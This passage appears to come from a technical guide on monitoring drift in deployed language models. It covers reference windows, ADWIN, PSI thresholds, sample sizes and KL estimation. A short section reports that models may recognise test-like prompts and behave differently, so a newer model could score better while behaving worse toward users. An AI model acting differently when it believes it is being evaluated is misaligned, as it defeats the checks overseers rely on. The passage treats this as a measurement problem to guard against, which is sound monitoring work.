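*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in content moderation. It compared older and newer online comments, which a small classifier sorted into toxic and harmless. The overall difference in text was 0.08, far below the paper's threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points. The contrast is partly due to a lax threshold, since the overall difference was only 0.28 even after a switch to a different dataset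 of deliberately difficult hate speech.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small manual comparison of Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable between versions, while responses to tasks that required JSON output changed more. The paper also reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, and suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. Because the comparison used only one response per day, ordinary sampling variation could explain the difference just as well.

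Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on two sets of prompts, one that stays the same and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. They measure the share of prompts for which the outcome changes, for example from answering to declining. They note that this share misses changes from a right answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering. The share is also above zero for an unchanged model. If a model declines a request 30% of the time, two runs will have different outcomes $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time, so the share needs a null test like any other statistic.

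They also warn that a tiny average loss can be concentrated in rare, severe cases. A representative sample contains few of these, so the operator can oversample them and then reduce their weight in the overall average, as in matching by request type.

Some questions are too easy to be useful for detecting drift. Suppose an update lowers the logit of the correct answer by 1 relative to the alternatives. On a question the model gets right 50% of the time, accuracy falls to 27%, and detecting the drop with 80% power takes about 66 responses in each window. On a question it gets right 99.9% of the time, accuracy falls to 99.7%, and detecting the drop with the same power takes about 9,900 responses in each window. As models improve, they answer more questions correctly almost every time, so a set that worked well two years ago can become insensitive. The operator should replace most of these easy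 questions with harder ones, but keep those on which any failure would be serious.

### Prompts that look like tests, and prompts the model has seen

Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. OpenAI says models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 99% to 100% of the conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements.

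If two versions of a model recognise tests equally well and react in the same way, some of the resulting error cancels when the operator compares them. But if the new version is better at recognising tests, its score could improve while its behaviour towards users stays the same or gets worse. Replayed requests largely avoid this problem, which is a good reason to measure misbehaviour with them even though they take more work than a written set of prompts.

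Probes can also leak into training data, especially if someone has published them. The model may then learn the answers, and its score will rise only on those questions. To check for this, the operator can write two similar sets, send one regularly and keep the other unused. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85% on the first set but is still 70% on the second, the model has probably learned the probes. Sending the second set exposes it too, so it can be used for this check only a few times. Border inputs are less vulnerable because they have no correct answer to learn.

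### Separate prompts for setting thresholds

The prompts used to set an alarm threshold should not be the ones later used to test for drift. Suppose an operator runs a null test on 200 prompts, keeps the 20 that varied least, and sets the threshold from their variation in the same run. Some of the 20 were stable only by luck, so they will vary more in the next run and set off the alarm too often. The operator can correct this by measuring the 20 again and setting the threshold from the new measurements.

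Border inputs show the same problem on a small scale. If a prompt gives one token 90% of the time and another 10%, B3IT selects it only when both tokens appear in three tries. Those tries therefore always split two to one, whatever the true shares, and would make a misleading reference. Using the 50 fresh samples as the reference avoids this.

Xin and colleagues likewise reserved half of their newer data for setting the classifier's decision threshold and chose retraining examples only from the other half. An operator who divides a probe set this way should keep all paraphrases of a question in the same part, because their results are correlated.

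## Which past period or model version should serve as the reference?

The same current measurements can show a large change or none, depending on what the operator compares them with. The operator has to decide how the reference window moves over time and which version of the model the reference measurements come from.

### Fixed, sliding, growing and adaptive windows

A fixed window keeps the same measurements until someone resets it. A sliding window has a constant length and moves forward with time, for example by always covering the previous day. A growing window keeps its starting point and takes in new measurements. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) describes a simple version in which the reference is a running average, and each measurement is added to it when it leaves the current window. An adaptive window changes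 its length according to the data.

The choice of reference matters most when a change is slow. Suppose an operator takes one measurement an hour, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the underlying value rises by $0.005\sigma$ an hour. The expected difference between the averages of two adjacent 24-hour windows is then $24 \times 0.005\sigma = 0.12\sigma$, which is less than half its standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/24} = 0.29\sigma$. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm on 7% of days, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. The field study of 189 endpoints used adjacent windows of this length for logprob tracking.

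The table compares the 24 hours that begin 30 days after the start of the drift with four possible references.

| Reference | Difference in averages | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 24 hours (sliding) | $0.12\sigma$ | 0.4 |
| Same 24 hours one week earlier (sliding, with a gap) | $0.84\sigma$ | 2.9 |
| All of the previous 30 days (growing) | $1.86\sigma$ | 9.0 |
| First 24 hours (fixed) | $3.6\sigma$ | 12.5 |

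With the fixed reference, the test would have had 80% power after about a week. Lengthening the sliding windows also increases its power. If both windows contain $n$ hours, the difference between them grows in proportion to $n$, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two adjacent windows of a week each would differ by 7.7 standard errors.

Long windows are worse at detecting brief faults. A six-hour fault shifts a one-week average by only 1/28 of the fault's size. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the same trade-off in data streams, where large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes.

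| Reference | Sudden change | Slow change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Shows it until a reset | Shows it once enough has built up | Shows every departure from the reference state, including ordinary weekends if the reference covers only weekdays |
| Sliding | Shows it until both windows lie after the change | Usually misses it if the windows are short and adjacent | Shows each switch, unless both windows cover whole cycles |
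| Growing | Shows it, but less and less as new data enter the reference | Shows it late, because the reference follows the drift | Shows it in weakened form, because the reference contains both states |
| Adaptive | Shows it, then drops older data | Shows it once the window is long enough | Treats a return to an old state as new if it has dropped the old data |

With adjacent 24-hour windows, the difference caused by a sudden change peaks after 24 hours and returns to zero after 48, even if the fault is still there, so an operator who ignores the alarm for two days gets no reminder. A fixed reference avoids this problem and makes a chart of the results easier to read. Pullu and colleagues used one for their retail data because changes in the statistic then come only from the current data, and because it takes much less computation.

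### How ADWIN chooses its own window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced the best-known adaptive method, ADWIN. It spares the user from guessing in advance how fast a change will be. The method keeps a single window $W$ of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each response was a refusal, and repeats these steps:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
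2. Split the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, and compute the average of each. Do this for every possible split.
3. Compare each difference between the two averages with a threshold $\varepsilon$.
4. If any difference exceeds its threshold, report a change and drop the oldest values until none does. Otherwise keep the whole window.

The threshold is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

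where $|W|$ is the number of values in the window and $\delta$ controls the rate of false alarms. Khan and Sadaoui call $m$ the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but it is half the harmonic mean. Using the full harmonic mean would make the threshold too low by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

Suppose a model has refused 5% of 1,000 requests when its refusal rate jumps to 30%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold for a split at the jump falls to 0.25 after about 100 new responses, and ADWIN reports a change. It then starts dropping old values, and by the time 200 new responses have arrived, only about 140 of the original 1,000 are left.

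ADWIN drops older values when it detects a change, which is useful for a program that has to adapt to new conditions but less useful for monitoring. After one alarm, a refusal rate of 30% gradually becomes its reference. An operator who uses ADWIN should store the dropped values elsewhere.

ADWIN also misses small changes. With 1,000 responses on each side of a split, the refusal rate has to move by 11 percentage points to be detected, while an ordinary test of a single split would detect a move of 2 points from 5%. Part of the difference arises because ADWIN tests every split, which requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. The rest arises because the threshold assumes the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have, and a refusal rate near 5% varies much less. A threshold based on the measured variance would detect smaller changes.

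In the slow-drift example, a version of ADWIN with a threshold of four standard errors would first report a change after about nine days. The window would then stay about nine days long, with its two halves $0.54\sigma$ apart, however far the signal had moved. An adaptive window can therefore detect slow drift, but it doesn't show how far the model is from where it started.

### The Window Dilemma

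Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that no choice of window solves the problem, because what a detector finds depends on where it divides the data. Their example is a stream of normally distributed values with standard deviation 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps ($\mu_i = i/10$). An analyst wants to compare the distribution at the start with the one at the end, but has only the values in between, and divides them at some step $k$. The table gives approximate results for three choices of $k$.

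| Division | Older part: mean (standard deviation) | Newer part: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 0.5 (1.0) | 5.5 (2.8) |
| $k = 50$ | 2.5 (1.8) | 7.5 (1.8) |
| $k = 90$ | 4.5 (2.8) | 9.5 (1.0) |
| True start and end | 0 (1) | 10 (1) |

A division near the start gives a good estimate of the starting distribution and a bad estimate of the final one. A division near the end does the reverse, and a division at the midpoint, the usual choice, gets both wrong. The difference in means is 5 in all three cases, half the true value, so moving the division does not correct the estimate.

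If the distributions in two windows really differ, the process that produced the data must have changed at some point. Hinder and colleagues, in their survey, treat such a difference as equivalent to drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an alarm shows at best that the chosen division of the data "exhibited what appears to be drift". Chance can produce a false alarm, but that is a separate problem with a measurable rate. The dilemma is a good reason to distrust estimates of how large a change was and when it happened, and not to take the absence of an alarm as proof of stability. For example, if a fault lasts from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. and the operator divides the data at midnight, each day contains six faulty hours and the daily averages are equal.

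The paper also argues that people usually can't check whether an alarm is correct, because the true dates of change in real data are unknown. Its experiments compare classifiers on 11 data streams, including electricity prices and insect measurements. A random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data had a median rank of 3 for accuracy. Simple classifiers that restarted whenever a drift detector raised an alarm had median ranks between 9 and 16. Regular retraining can therefore matter more than detection for keeping a classifier accurate. But a company that uses a language model through a rented API can't retrain it, and still needs to know when it has changed.

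The dilemma is much less serious when an operator reruns the same probe set and knows when each version went into service. The date of the update is then the right place to divide the data, because each window contains only one version if nothing else changed. The operator can also check an alarm by rerunning the old version on the same prompts, if someone has kept it.

Another advantage is that the operator decides when to take measurements. Values in a data stream arrive at a rate the operator doesn't control, so a large sample has to cover a long period, during which the distribution may shift. With a language model, the operator can instead send 500 requests within an hour and get a large sample from almost a single moment, though that hour may be unusual.

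Choosing a reference period remains difficult when a change is unannounced or has no single date. Anthropic's routing error spread in stages, so no single date in August 2025 separated a correct service from a uniformly faulty one. When a provider introduces an update in stages, the operator should leave the transition period out of both the reference and comparison windows. Outside users who don't know the dates have to search for them, as ADWIN does, which makes detection less sensitive.

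### Which version to compare with

Four sources of reference measurements are common, and each answers a different question.

| Reference | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The version that passed evaluation | Does the model still behave as it did when we accepted it? | Cannot show whether a difference is recent |
| Released weights, run locally | Does the provider serve the published model? | Requires open weights, and differences in software or system prompt can look like changes to the model |
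| Last week's service | Has anything changed in the past week? | Misses slow drift and older faults |
| A matched harmless fine-tune | Did the content of the training data cause the change? | Requires the training recipe and an extra training run |

Suppose a provider has served a 4-bit version of an open-weight model since launching its service. A customer evaluated the service in March and approved it. In June, a comparison with the released weights shows a difference, but comparisons with the previous week's service and with the March measurements show none. All three results are correct. The service is stable and still behaves as it did when the customer approved it, but it has never matched the published model.

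For a company with a product built on a model, the most useful reference is usually the version that passed evaluation, because it is the only one somebody has checked. The evaluation must have covered the service customers will use, including its system prompt and reasoning setting. A team that evaluated a model on its own servers and then deployed it elsewhere should first compare those two systems.

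The operator should keep the old model's weights as well as its measurements. Stored averages allow only comparisons planned in advance, but the operator can calculate new statistics from stored responses. With the weights, the operator can also run new prompts through the old model, which matters if users start asking about something the original probe set does not cover.

Customers can't keep the weights of a closed model, but some providers offer dated versions alongside a name that always points to the latest one. While both are available, the customer can send each prompt to both in random order. Changes in server load or network conditions then affect the two samples about equally, whereas they could distort a comparison with last month's measurements. A dated version fixes the model but not necessarily the hardware and software that run it. If those change, the outputs of both versions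 could shift together, so the customer also needs stored measurements from an earlier date to detect the shift.

A matched fine-tune on harmless data, like the one in Kaplan's study, is the right reference for judging what the model learned from its training data. It must use the same number of examples, the same format and the same training settings as the version under test, or the comparison will include the effects of any differences. The operator should train it with several random seeds to see how much the reference varies by chance.

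### Daily and weekly cycles

A reference can mislead if it comes from a different time of day or week than the current measurements. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for daily and weekly cycles in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They sent it the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The answers, scored on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.632 and showed no long-term trend.

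Using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, Tschisgale and Wulff found six waves with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to these waves, which together move the score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may use cheaper methods at busy times, but they did not test this.

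The reported figures suggest that chance could explain the result. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each against a 5% threshold, so around four would exceed it even without any cycles. Random sampling would also account for almost all of the variance in the averages. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling alone would give averages of ten a standard deviation of $0.260/\sqrt{10} = 0.082$. The reported strength of the six components, together with their 20% share of the variance, implies a standard deviation of about 0.083 for the actual averages.

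Cycles are still plausible, because server load affects batching, which affects rounding. Live traffic also has cycles, because people ask different questions at work and at weekends. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over one or more full weeks, which is sensible even if the cycles they reported turn out to be noise.

If a statistic averages 0.65 on weekdays and 0.60 at weekends, adjacent one-day windows differ by 0.05 every Saturday and every Monday. Seven-day windows average 0.636 whatever day they start on. An operator who needs faster results can compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. In the slow-drift example, the drift across a one-week gap was also seven times the drift between adjacent days.

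### Several servers, and faults in the reference

A large service runs many copies of a model on different machines, and these copies can differ slightly. If their averages vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and a window contains $n$ responses spread evenly over $k$ machines, the variance of the window's average is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of single responses on one machine. More responses reduce only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, $s$ is 30 points and each window has 10,000 responses. If each window comes from one machine, and not the same one, two windows must differ by 2.9 points before a test at the 5% level reports a change. With ten machines in each window, 1.2 points are enough. A reference from a single machine will therefore raise false alarms if the threshold allows only for sampling noise, however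 many responses it contains.

An operator can record which machine produced each response and keep a reference for each type of hardware. The operator can then tell whether the model changed or traffic moved from one type to another. Recording the machine also makes local faults easier to find, because a fault on one of 20 machines shifts the overall average by only a twentieth as much as it shifts that machine's own average. Outside users can't choose the machine, so they should spread their reference requests over many hours and days.

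The reference may also contain the fault that the operator wants to detect. If a fault affects all current responses and also affected half of those in the reference, the difference between the averages is half as large as it would be with a clean reference, and detecting it takes about four times as many samples. A reference from mid-August 2025 would have included Anthropic's routing error at its early rate of 0.8%, but this would have done little harm because the later peak of 16% would still have stood out. A reference from the peak would have hidden the error, and the monitor would have raised an alarm when the error was fixed.

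Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2019), in *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, call this contamination of the reference, and the resulting failure to notice faults masking. Their remedy for references that update themselves is to make unusual items less likely to enter. Each new item gets an anomaly score $S$, which measures how unlike the current reference it is, and a priority

$$p = u^{1/w}, \qquad w = e^{-0.96\,S}$$

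where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An item with $S = 0$ has an average priority of 0.5, and one with $S = 3$ an average of 0.05. The new item replaces the oldest stored item with a lower priority, if there is one.

The method suits rare, conspicuous faults. It does not help if most of the reference is already faulty, because faulty items then get low scores. It also does little against a small shift in every response, because no single item looks unusual. An operator with a fixed reference can catch more faults by checking it at the start. Comparing each day in the reference with the others can reveal a fault that began partway through. Finding a fault that was present throughout requires an independent check, such as a comparison with an older version or the released weights, or a person reading the answers.

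### Resetting the reference after an update

After the operator accepts an update, comparisons with the old version will show a difference every day, so the operator needs a new reference. The operator should not replace the reference automatically after every alarm, because faults would then become part of it. The updated model should become the reference only after it passes the same evaluation as the version it replaces.

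The new reference should consist of fresh measurements taken over at least a full week, starting after the update has reached all servers. The measurements that triggered the alarm are a poor choice because they were selected partly for being extreme. The operator should also repeat the null test, because the new version may have a different noise floor. A change to the prompts, the temperature or the scoring method also requires a new reference, even if the model is the same.

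Repeatedly resetting the reference can hide a gradual decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first.

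They simulated a company that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program. The program's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved one of these and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. In one simulation, every proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that was lowered switched each time. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the program in use at the end.

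| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |

When the policy compared proposals only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell by 7 points and specificity by almost as much, although each update had passed a test. Comparing only with the first version prevented this but failed in the other simulation, where the program had improved so much that a proposal could be much worse than the current version and still beat the first. Comparing with all approved versions worked in both simulations.

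The stricter policy can lower performance by delaying the approval of good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 when proposals were compared with all approved versions and 0.771 when they were compared with only the last one. These simulations assume a constant population of patients and use only two measures of quality. The same reasoning applies equally to language models, whose providers can release updates far more often than a drug company can.

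Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers accuracy on its probe set by less than 2 points compared with the previous version. Eight updates that each lowered accuracy by 1.5 points would all pass, and accuracy would end up 12 points lower. If the company also allows a total drop of at most 4 points from the version that passed its original evaluation, the third update would exceed that limit. The company can then repeat the full evaluation and decide whether to accept the lower accuracy. If accuracy has risen since the original evaluation, the company should also compare updates with the best version so far, for the reason the second simulation illustrates.

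Distances between distributions can add up in the same way. For a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the MMD (before squaring),

$$d(P_0, P_n) \le d(P_0, P_1) + d(P_1, P_2) + \dots + d(P_{n-1}, P_n)$$

Ten updates of 0.05 each can therefore leave the model anywhere from 0 to 0.5 away from the first version. If the updates moved it in unrelated directions, the distance would be about $0.05 \times \sqrt{10} = 0.16$. Only a direct comparison with the first version shows the actual distance. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the sum of the KL values for each update is not an upper limit on the KL divergence from the first version.

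With a stored probe set, the extra comparisons require no new requests, because the operator can compare the same current responses with every stored reference. They do increase the number of tests, and with it the chance of a false alarm. A fixed and a recent reference together also help to explain an alarm:

| Compared with the last accepted version | Compared with the version that passed the original evaluation | Likely explanation |
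|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | No change that the measurements can detect |
| Difference | Difference | A new change |
| No difference | Difference | Accepted updates, or small changes that have added up |
| Difference | No difference | A return to the original behaviour, for example because the provider withdrew an update |

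## How many samples does a stable divergence estimate need?

Two samples from an unchanged model almost never match exactly, and a divergence cannot be negative, so its estimate comes out above zero even when the model has not drifted. An operator who ignores this can mistake sampling noise for drift when the sample is small. Raising the alarm threshold enough to avoid that mistake may cause the operator to miss real changes in large samples.

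### How large is PSI when nothing has changed?

Suppose an operator sorts responses into $r$ categories, with $n$ responses in the reference window and $m$ in the current one. If $\hat p_j$ and $\hat q_j$ are the observed shares of category $j$, and $p_j$ is its true share, PSI is approximately

$$\mathrm{PSI} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{(\hat p_j - \hat q_j)^2}{p_j}$$

when the differences are small. For an unchanged model, the average of $(\hat p_j - \hat q_j)^2$ is $p_j(1-p_j)(1/n + 1/m)$. Dividing by $p_j$ leaves $(1-p_j)(1/n+1/m)$, and adding up the categories gives

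$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PSI}] \approx (r-1)\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right)$$

The sampling errors do not cancel, because the formula squares them before adding.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on Yurdakul and Naranjo's result that, without drift, $\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold for PSI is the 95th percentile of that distribution (16.9 for ten categories) multiplied by $1/n + 1/m$.

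Banks have long used PSI with fixed cut-offs to monitor credit models. A value below 0.10 counts as little change, and one above 0.25 as a significant change that requires action. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these cut-offs without reference to error rates. The table shows what happens with ten categories when the model has not changed.

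| Responses in each window | Average PSI | 5% threshold | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With 100 responses in each window, an unchanged model usually looks as if it has changed. With 10,000, the lower cut-off is about 30 times as high as it needs to be. The refusal rates of 4.8% and 13.2% in the earlier example have a PSI of 0.093, so a near-tripling of refusals would count as "little change" under the customary reading. But with two categories and 200 responses on each side, 0.093 is well above the 5% threshold of 0.038.

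Ba gives a similar example of input drift. A bank's chatbot receives 5,000 requests a week in five categories, and the share that ask about an account balance rises from 25% to 33%. PSI is only 0.036, but multiplying it by $nm/(n+m) = 2{,}500$ gives about 90, far above the threshold of 9.5.

Some users multiply PSI by $m$ alone, which is right only if the reference is so large that its sampling error is negligible. With two windows of equal size and five categories, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 31.5% in theory, and to between 31.6% and 33.4% in Ba's simulations. With the correct multiplier, the simulated rate was 5.8% for 100 samples in each window and 5.1% for 500.

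The same approach works for other divergences. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) derives chi-squared benchmarks for KL and JS. For small differences, KL is about half of PSI and JS about an eighth, so a threshold copied from one divergence to another would be wrong by the corresponding factor. With ten categories and 200 responses in each window, an unchanged model has an average KL of 0.045 and an average JS of 0.011.

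Raw PSI can also change with traffic volume. With ten categories and a reference of 10,000 responses, an unchanged model has an average PSI of about 0.005 on a weekday with 2,000 responses and 0.046 on a Sunday with 200. Subtracting the expected value for each day's sample size removes this difference in averages, although Sunday's figures will still vary more.

With very large windows, the test detects changes too small to matter. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes a chi-squared measure whose critical values depend on the sample size, the number of categories and how much change the user will tolerate. The same idea can be applied to PSI. Suppose an operator has ten categories and 10,000 responses in each window, and accepts a true PSI of up to 0.02. If the true PSI were 0.02, sampling error would push the estimate above 0.029 only 5% of the time, so 0.029 is a suitable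 threshold.

### How large should each window be?

A low false-alarm rate is useless if the test also misses real changes. Let $D$ be the true size of a change, and let $V_1/n + V_2/m$ be the variance of its estimate, with one term from each window. To detect the change reliably, $D$ must be at least $c$ standard errors, where $c = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ for 80% power at the 5% level. Solving for the current window gives Ba's planning rule:

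$$m \ge \frac{c^2\, n V_2}{n D^2 - c^2 V_1}$$

The denominator must be positive. If $nD^2 \le c^2V_1$, the noise from the reference alone is too large, whatever the size of the current window.

Suppose a model's share of correct answers falls from 90% to 80%. A standard test of two proportions needs about 200 independent answers in each window to detect this drop. The planning rule also applies to this test, with $D = 0.10$, $V_1 = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $V_2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

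| Answers in the reference window | Answers needed in the current window |
|---|---|
| 70 | No number is enough |
| 80 | 1,070 |
| 100 | 430 |
| 200 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 135 |
| Unlimited | 126 |

Lengthening a short reference greatly reduces the number of answers needed per check, but going from 1,000 reference answers to an unlimited number reduces it by only nine. The operator collects the reference once but a new current window for each check, so making the reference several times as long as the current window is usually worthwhile.

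Ba applies the rule to estimates of KL and other divergences, where it requires more data than necessary. For the fall from 90% to 80%, the rule requires about 710 answers in each window instead of 200. KL grows with the square of a small change, so its relative error is twice that of the change itself, and an estimate needs about four times as many samples to be $c$ standard errors from zero. But Ba recommends a different test for the alarm, the likelihood-ratio test or G-test, which is nearly equivalent to PSI with the correct multiplier and doesn't need the extra samples.

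An operator planning for that alarm can use

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI} \ge \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 7.8 for two categories, 11.9 for five and 15.7 for ten, again for 80% power at the 5% level. The fall from 90% to 80% has a PSI of 0.081, which gives 194 answers in each window. In one of Ba's worked examples, a team with a five-category reference of 5,000 requests wants to detect a KL of 0.015 with 90% power. Ba's rule calls for 2,418 current requests, but about 570 would be enough for the G-test.

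Ba's simulations of power are also hard to reconcile with the theory. With five categories and 1,000 samples in each window, the G-test reportedly detected a KL of 0.01 in 27.8% of runs, but the formula in the same paper implies about 72%. The false-alarm simulations match the theory closely, so the thresholds look sound, but the reported power figures are a poor basis for choosing sample sizes.

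### Why counting tokens fails

The expected PSI of an unchanged model includes a term of $(1-p_j)(1/n+1/m)$ for every category, so a token with a probability of one in a million adds about as much noise as one with a probability of 1%. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two windows of 10,000 sampled tokens each, the expected PSI is about 26, roughly a hundred times the higher of the two customary cut-offs.

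The formula is not valid at that point, because the chi-squared approximation needs an expected count of at least 5 in every category. Each window would need more than 640,000 tokens if all tokens were equally common, and far more in practice. With smaller windows, many rare tokens will appear in only one of the two, which makes PSI infinite. JS stays finite but can be just as misleading. If all tokens were equally likely, two samples of 1,000 would share only about eight tokens, and the estimated JS would be close to its maximum of 0.69 even though both samples came from the same distribution.

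The number of samples needed depends on how many tokens have a realistic chance of appearing. At a single position after a fixed prompt, that number may be very small. A border input has two or three likely first tokens, so a few dozen samples can be enough to describe their distribution well. Estimation is harder when an operator pools tokens over many prompts and positions, because the pooled distribution includes many rare tokens.

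One solution is to group the tokens or responses. An operator could count the nine most common first tokens separately and put everything else in a tenth category. With 2,000 responses in each window, the 5% threshold for PSI would be 0.017. The operator has to fix the categories before anyone looks at the current window, or they may choose the grouping that happens to show the largest difference. Grouping also hides changes within a category, so if "Sure" and "Yes" are both in the tenth, the model can replace one with the other without affecting the result.

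MMD avoids the problem in another way. With a kernel that scores 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$$

There is no division by $p_j$, so rare tokens add almost no noise. If an operator inserts the observed shares, the average estimate for an unchanged model is less than $1/n + 1/m$, however large the vocabulary is. The usual estimator leaves out the pairing of each item with itself, which makes this average exactly zero. Some estimates are then negative, which is normal for an unbiased estimate of a quantity close to zero.

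An unbiased estimate can still be insensitive to some changes. If a token's probability doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, that adds only $10^{-8}$ to the squared MMD. This kernel is therefore good at detecting changes in common tokens but poor with rare ones, such as a foreign character that should never appear. An operator who worries about such tokens should count them directly.

### A less noisy estimate of KL

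An operator with the weights can compute the KL divergence at each position exactly from the full next-token distributions, without counting tokens. Sampling error then comes only from the choice of texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares this approach with the simpler one of using only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

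Draw $M$ responses from the reference model $P$ and let $y^{(m)}_t$ be the token at position $t$ of response $m$. As before, $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text. The simple estimate adds up the log ratios of the sampled tokens:

$$\hat K_{\text{simple}} = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t \ln\frac{p_t\big(y^{(m)}_t\big)}{q_t\big(y^{(m)}_t\big)}$$

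Suppose $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% at some position, while $Q$ gives them 50% each. The log ratio is 0.182 if the first token comes up and −0.223 if the second does. Its average under $P$ is $0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 = 0.020$, which is the KL divergence at this position. Each log ratio is about ten times as large in magnitude as the divergence it estimates, and the second has the wrong sign.

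Since both distributions are known, there is no reason to rely on which token came up. The improved estimate replaces each log ratio with its average over the whole vocabulary:

$$\hat K_{\text{exact}} = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t \sum_i p_{t,i} \ln\frac{p_{t,i}}{q_{t,i}}$$

Given the preceding text, the inner sum is the expected value of the term it replaces, so the estimate still has the correct average. It can never be negative, because every inner sum is a KL divergence. For the variance, write $A_t$ for the log ratio at position $t$ and split it into two parts:

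$$\operatorname{Var}(A_t) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A_t \mid y_{<t}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(A_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The replacement removes the variance that comes from the random choice of token but keeps the variance that comes from differences between the preceding texts. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization.

The variance of the whole sum can increase, because errors at different positions can offset each other in the simple estimate. Amini and colleagues state a theorem that it never increases, which is too strong. Suppose $P$ opens with "A" or "B" with equal probability, while $Q$ gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. $P$ always continues with "C", to which $Q$ gives a probability of 1 after "A" and 1/3 after "B". Both complete responses then have a probability of 1/2 under $P$ and 1/4 under $Q$. The simple estimate always equals the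 true divergence, $\ln 2 = 0.69$, while the improved estimate is 0.14 after "A" and 1.24 after "B".

Such neat cancellation is unlikely in real text, and the experiment showed a gain. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared it with the original on 512 prompts, drawing 4,000 responses to each prompt. Both methods gave an average KL of 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimate and 0.11 for the improved one. The improved estimate therefore has about half the variance and needs about half as many responses for the same precision. A popular alternative, which adds $Q(y)/P(y) - 1$ to each response's log ratio, did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54.

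The gain should be larger for the small changes that monitoring is meant to detect. If the KL divergence over a whole response is 0.02, the simple log ratio has a variance of about twice that, or 0.04, and a standard deviation of about 0.2. Estimating the KL with a standard error of 10%, or 0.002, would take $(0.2/0.002)^2 = 10{,}000$ responses. If the exact KL had a standard deviation of 0.02 across responses, as large as its mean, the improved estimate would need 100 responses.

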